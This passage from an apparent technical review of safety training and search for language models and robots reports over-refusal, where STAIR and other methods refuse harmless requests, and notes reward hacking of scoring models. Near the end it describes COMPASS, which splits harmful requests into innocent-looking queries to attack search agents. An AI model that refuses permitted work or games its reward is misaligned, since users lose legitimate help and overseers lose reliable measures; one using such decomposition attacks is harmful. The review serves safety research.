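|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pretraining data | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with the tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |
| Ordinary pretraining, tag taught only in fine-tuning | about 30% |

Teaching the tag late gave much less protection. But the model with the 8.4% rate had apparently also learned from the rewritten data, so the timing of the tag may explain only part of the difference.

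*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that varied when the tag and the other safety data were introduced. Before that point, the models trained on safe text alone. Safe Beam Search generally worked best when the safety data were present from the start. With ordinary sampling, the models were usually safest when the safety data were introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. A developer therefore has to decide early in pretraining whether the finished system will use search.

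Attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the prompt were an exception. Safe Beam Search did much better against them when the safety data came later. Introducing the safety data early also made the search refuse harmless requests slightly more often, though a larger share of the answers it gave were helpful.

### Training for the best or worst of several answers

Standard preference training assumes that users see a single sample from the policy. If the system returns the best of four samples, the policy's typical answer matters less than its best ones. The policy's worst answers matter more when an attacker can ask four times and keep the most harmful answer.

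*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) proves that a developer can account for any known sampling procedure by changing only the reward in the training objective. The goal is for the trained model to beat the original as often as possible when both use the procedure, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original.

In practice, they sample 100 answers to each training prompt from the original model. They then replace an answer's reward with *u*, the share of those samples that it beats. This puts every prompt on the same scale. Finally, they transform *u* to suit the procedure and run ordinary reinforcement learning. These are transformations that worked well for four samples:

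| *u* | Best of four: *e*^(10*u*) | Worst of four: −*e*^(−10*u*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 148 | −0.007 |
| 0.9 | 8,103 | −0.0001 |
| 1 | 22,026 | −0.00005 |

For the best of four, nearly all the reward comes from the very best answers. For the worst of four, moving an answer from the bottom to the 10% mark gains 0.63, while moving it from the middle to the top gains less than 0.01, so the policy learns mainly to avoid its worst answers.

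Compared with the best existing method, the best-of-four win rate rose by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries, and the worst-of-four win rate rose by up to 5% on harmlessness. A win means only that a larger reward model scored one answer higher than another, so the 5% doesn't measure how many fewer answers were harmful.

Transforming the reward does not remove its errors. For best-of-four sampling, the transformation puts most weight on the highest-scoring answers, where exploiting scoring errors does the most damage. Balashankar and colleagues found that putting rewards on a common scale reduced reward hacking, but they did not test a safety filter combined with Best-of-N.

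### What training saves

In theory, a policy can learn to give the results of Best-of-N in a single sample. When a model has many answers that are each unlikely, Beirami and colleagues' formula for Best-of-N simplifies to

$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x)=N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,u(y)^{N-1}$$

A developer can train with log *u* as the reward and set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, to 1/(*N* − 1). The best policy is then proportional to π_ref × exp((*N* − 1) log *u*), which is the same distribution. This policy generates one answer per query instead of *N*.

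STAIR's training takes far more search than this. It runs 200 trials per prompt on 10,000 prompts in each of three rounds, or about six million trials in total. A system using Best-of-8 writes seven extra answers per query, so it would write six million extra answers after about 860,000 queries. This comparison ignores scoring and weight updates, and the trained policy still writes out its reasoning for every answer.

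*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured both the saving and the loss of safety for simulated household robots. When a robot did something unsafe, GPT-4o identified the step responsible and advised the robot how to correct it. The simulator returned to that step and the robot tried again. DPO then trained the robot to prefer the corrected action to the original one in the same situation.

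The table shows how often the robot completed a task safely. The critic in the last column advised the untrained robot while it worked.

| Tasks | Untrained | Trained, no critic | Untrained, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tasks excluded from training | 3.1% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Tasks with a distracting object added | 5.1% | 35.5% | 52.4% |
| Tasks with a different target object | 4.8% | 46.9% | 61.6% |

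Training provided between 64% and 74% of the critic's benefit and took 1,875 calls to GPT-4o and 67 GPU-hours. A critic that checked all eight steps of an average task would reach that number of calls after about 235 tasks. A critic used only when the simulator detected a problem would reach it after about 1,066 tasks. These comparisons count only calls, not money or total computing.

The 28.1% rate is nine of 32 tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 32 tasks to choose when to stop training. They stopped after 30 updates; with training continued to 150, the rate fell to 3.4%. The higher rates in the other two rows may partly reflect familiarity, since those tests used modified versions of the benchmark's own tasks. The simulator also gave the critic exact safety rules, which real robots don't have.

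### Errors that become habits

Like a badly set λ, a systematic mistake in the search score is harder to correct once a policy has learned from it.

If the score wrongly favors a harmful answer, training on the search results and then searching again with the same score can make that answer much more frequent. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the score ranks it first. Best-of-20 then returns it 18% of the time. A policy that imitates Best-of-20 perfectly also gives it in 18% of single samples. Running Best-of-20 on that policy returns it 98% of the time, because the two stages together are equivalent to choosing from 400 original samples.

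STAIR is somewhat exposed to this problem because the policy rates its own answers, and those ratings shape both the next policy and the process reward model. If the policy rates a harmful answer as safe, the error can carry over to both. Beam search still improved STAIR's results as judged by a separate model, GPT-4o, so such errors did not dominate in those tests.

A model can also learn to refuse too much. STAIR's score on a test of privacy judgement fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third. Zhang and colleagues attribute a much larger fall in another method's score to refusals of harmless questions about privacy, which might explain this one too. Independent tests differ on how often STAIR refuses harmless requests. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, found that it resisted jailbreaks well but refused many harmless requests. In *Beyond Surface-Level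 Detection* (2025), it refused only about 6% of harmless tasks, the lowest rate of the defences compared.

Some of a trained model's habits come from the rules used to make its training data. In STAIR's training examples, the response to a harmful request is a short refusal with no further guidance. Cao and colleagues object that a flat refusal can do harm when someone mentions self-harm, and they train their model to give a supportive answer in such cases.

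A policy can also learn to depend on help it won't have later. When Lee and colleagues left the critic's advice in the training prompts, the robot safely completed only 13.8% of tasks on its own, compared with 28.1% when they removed the advice. In one case, the robot's reasoning cited guidance that was no longer in its instructions.

### Prompts and hazards outside the training data

A trained policy has to generalise from the search results it was trained on, whereas a run-time search examines every request, including kinds that nobody anticipated. After three rounds, STAIR's policy scored 1.00 on plain harmful requests and 0.97 against one kind of jailbreak, but only 0.79 against the other, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

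The robots showed a similar pattern. On another benchmark, SafetyALFRED, Lee and colleagues' method raised the rate of correct actions from 3% to 43% for hazards that could damage property. For falls and trips, where it had produced no training pairs, the rate rose only from 0% to 8%. For food spoilage it stayed at 8%.

Covering more kinds of danger may matter more than collecting more examples of each. Cao and colleagues found that training on 500 of their 80,000 examples gave results comparable to training on the full set. Their examples came from prompting other models, however, so the finding may not hold for data from tree search.

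Search can also help find the missing cases. *COMPASS* (2026) uses MCTS to attack agents that look up information. It searches for ways to split a harmful request into innocent-looking queries, and favours attacks that are hard to notice. Training then corrects the agent at the step where it first went wrong in each attack. This extends training to attacks that the developers didn't write, but the search still needs a model to judge which results are harmful.
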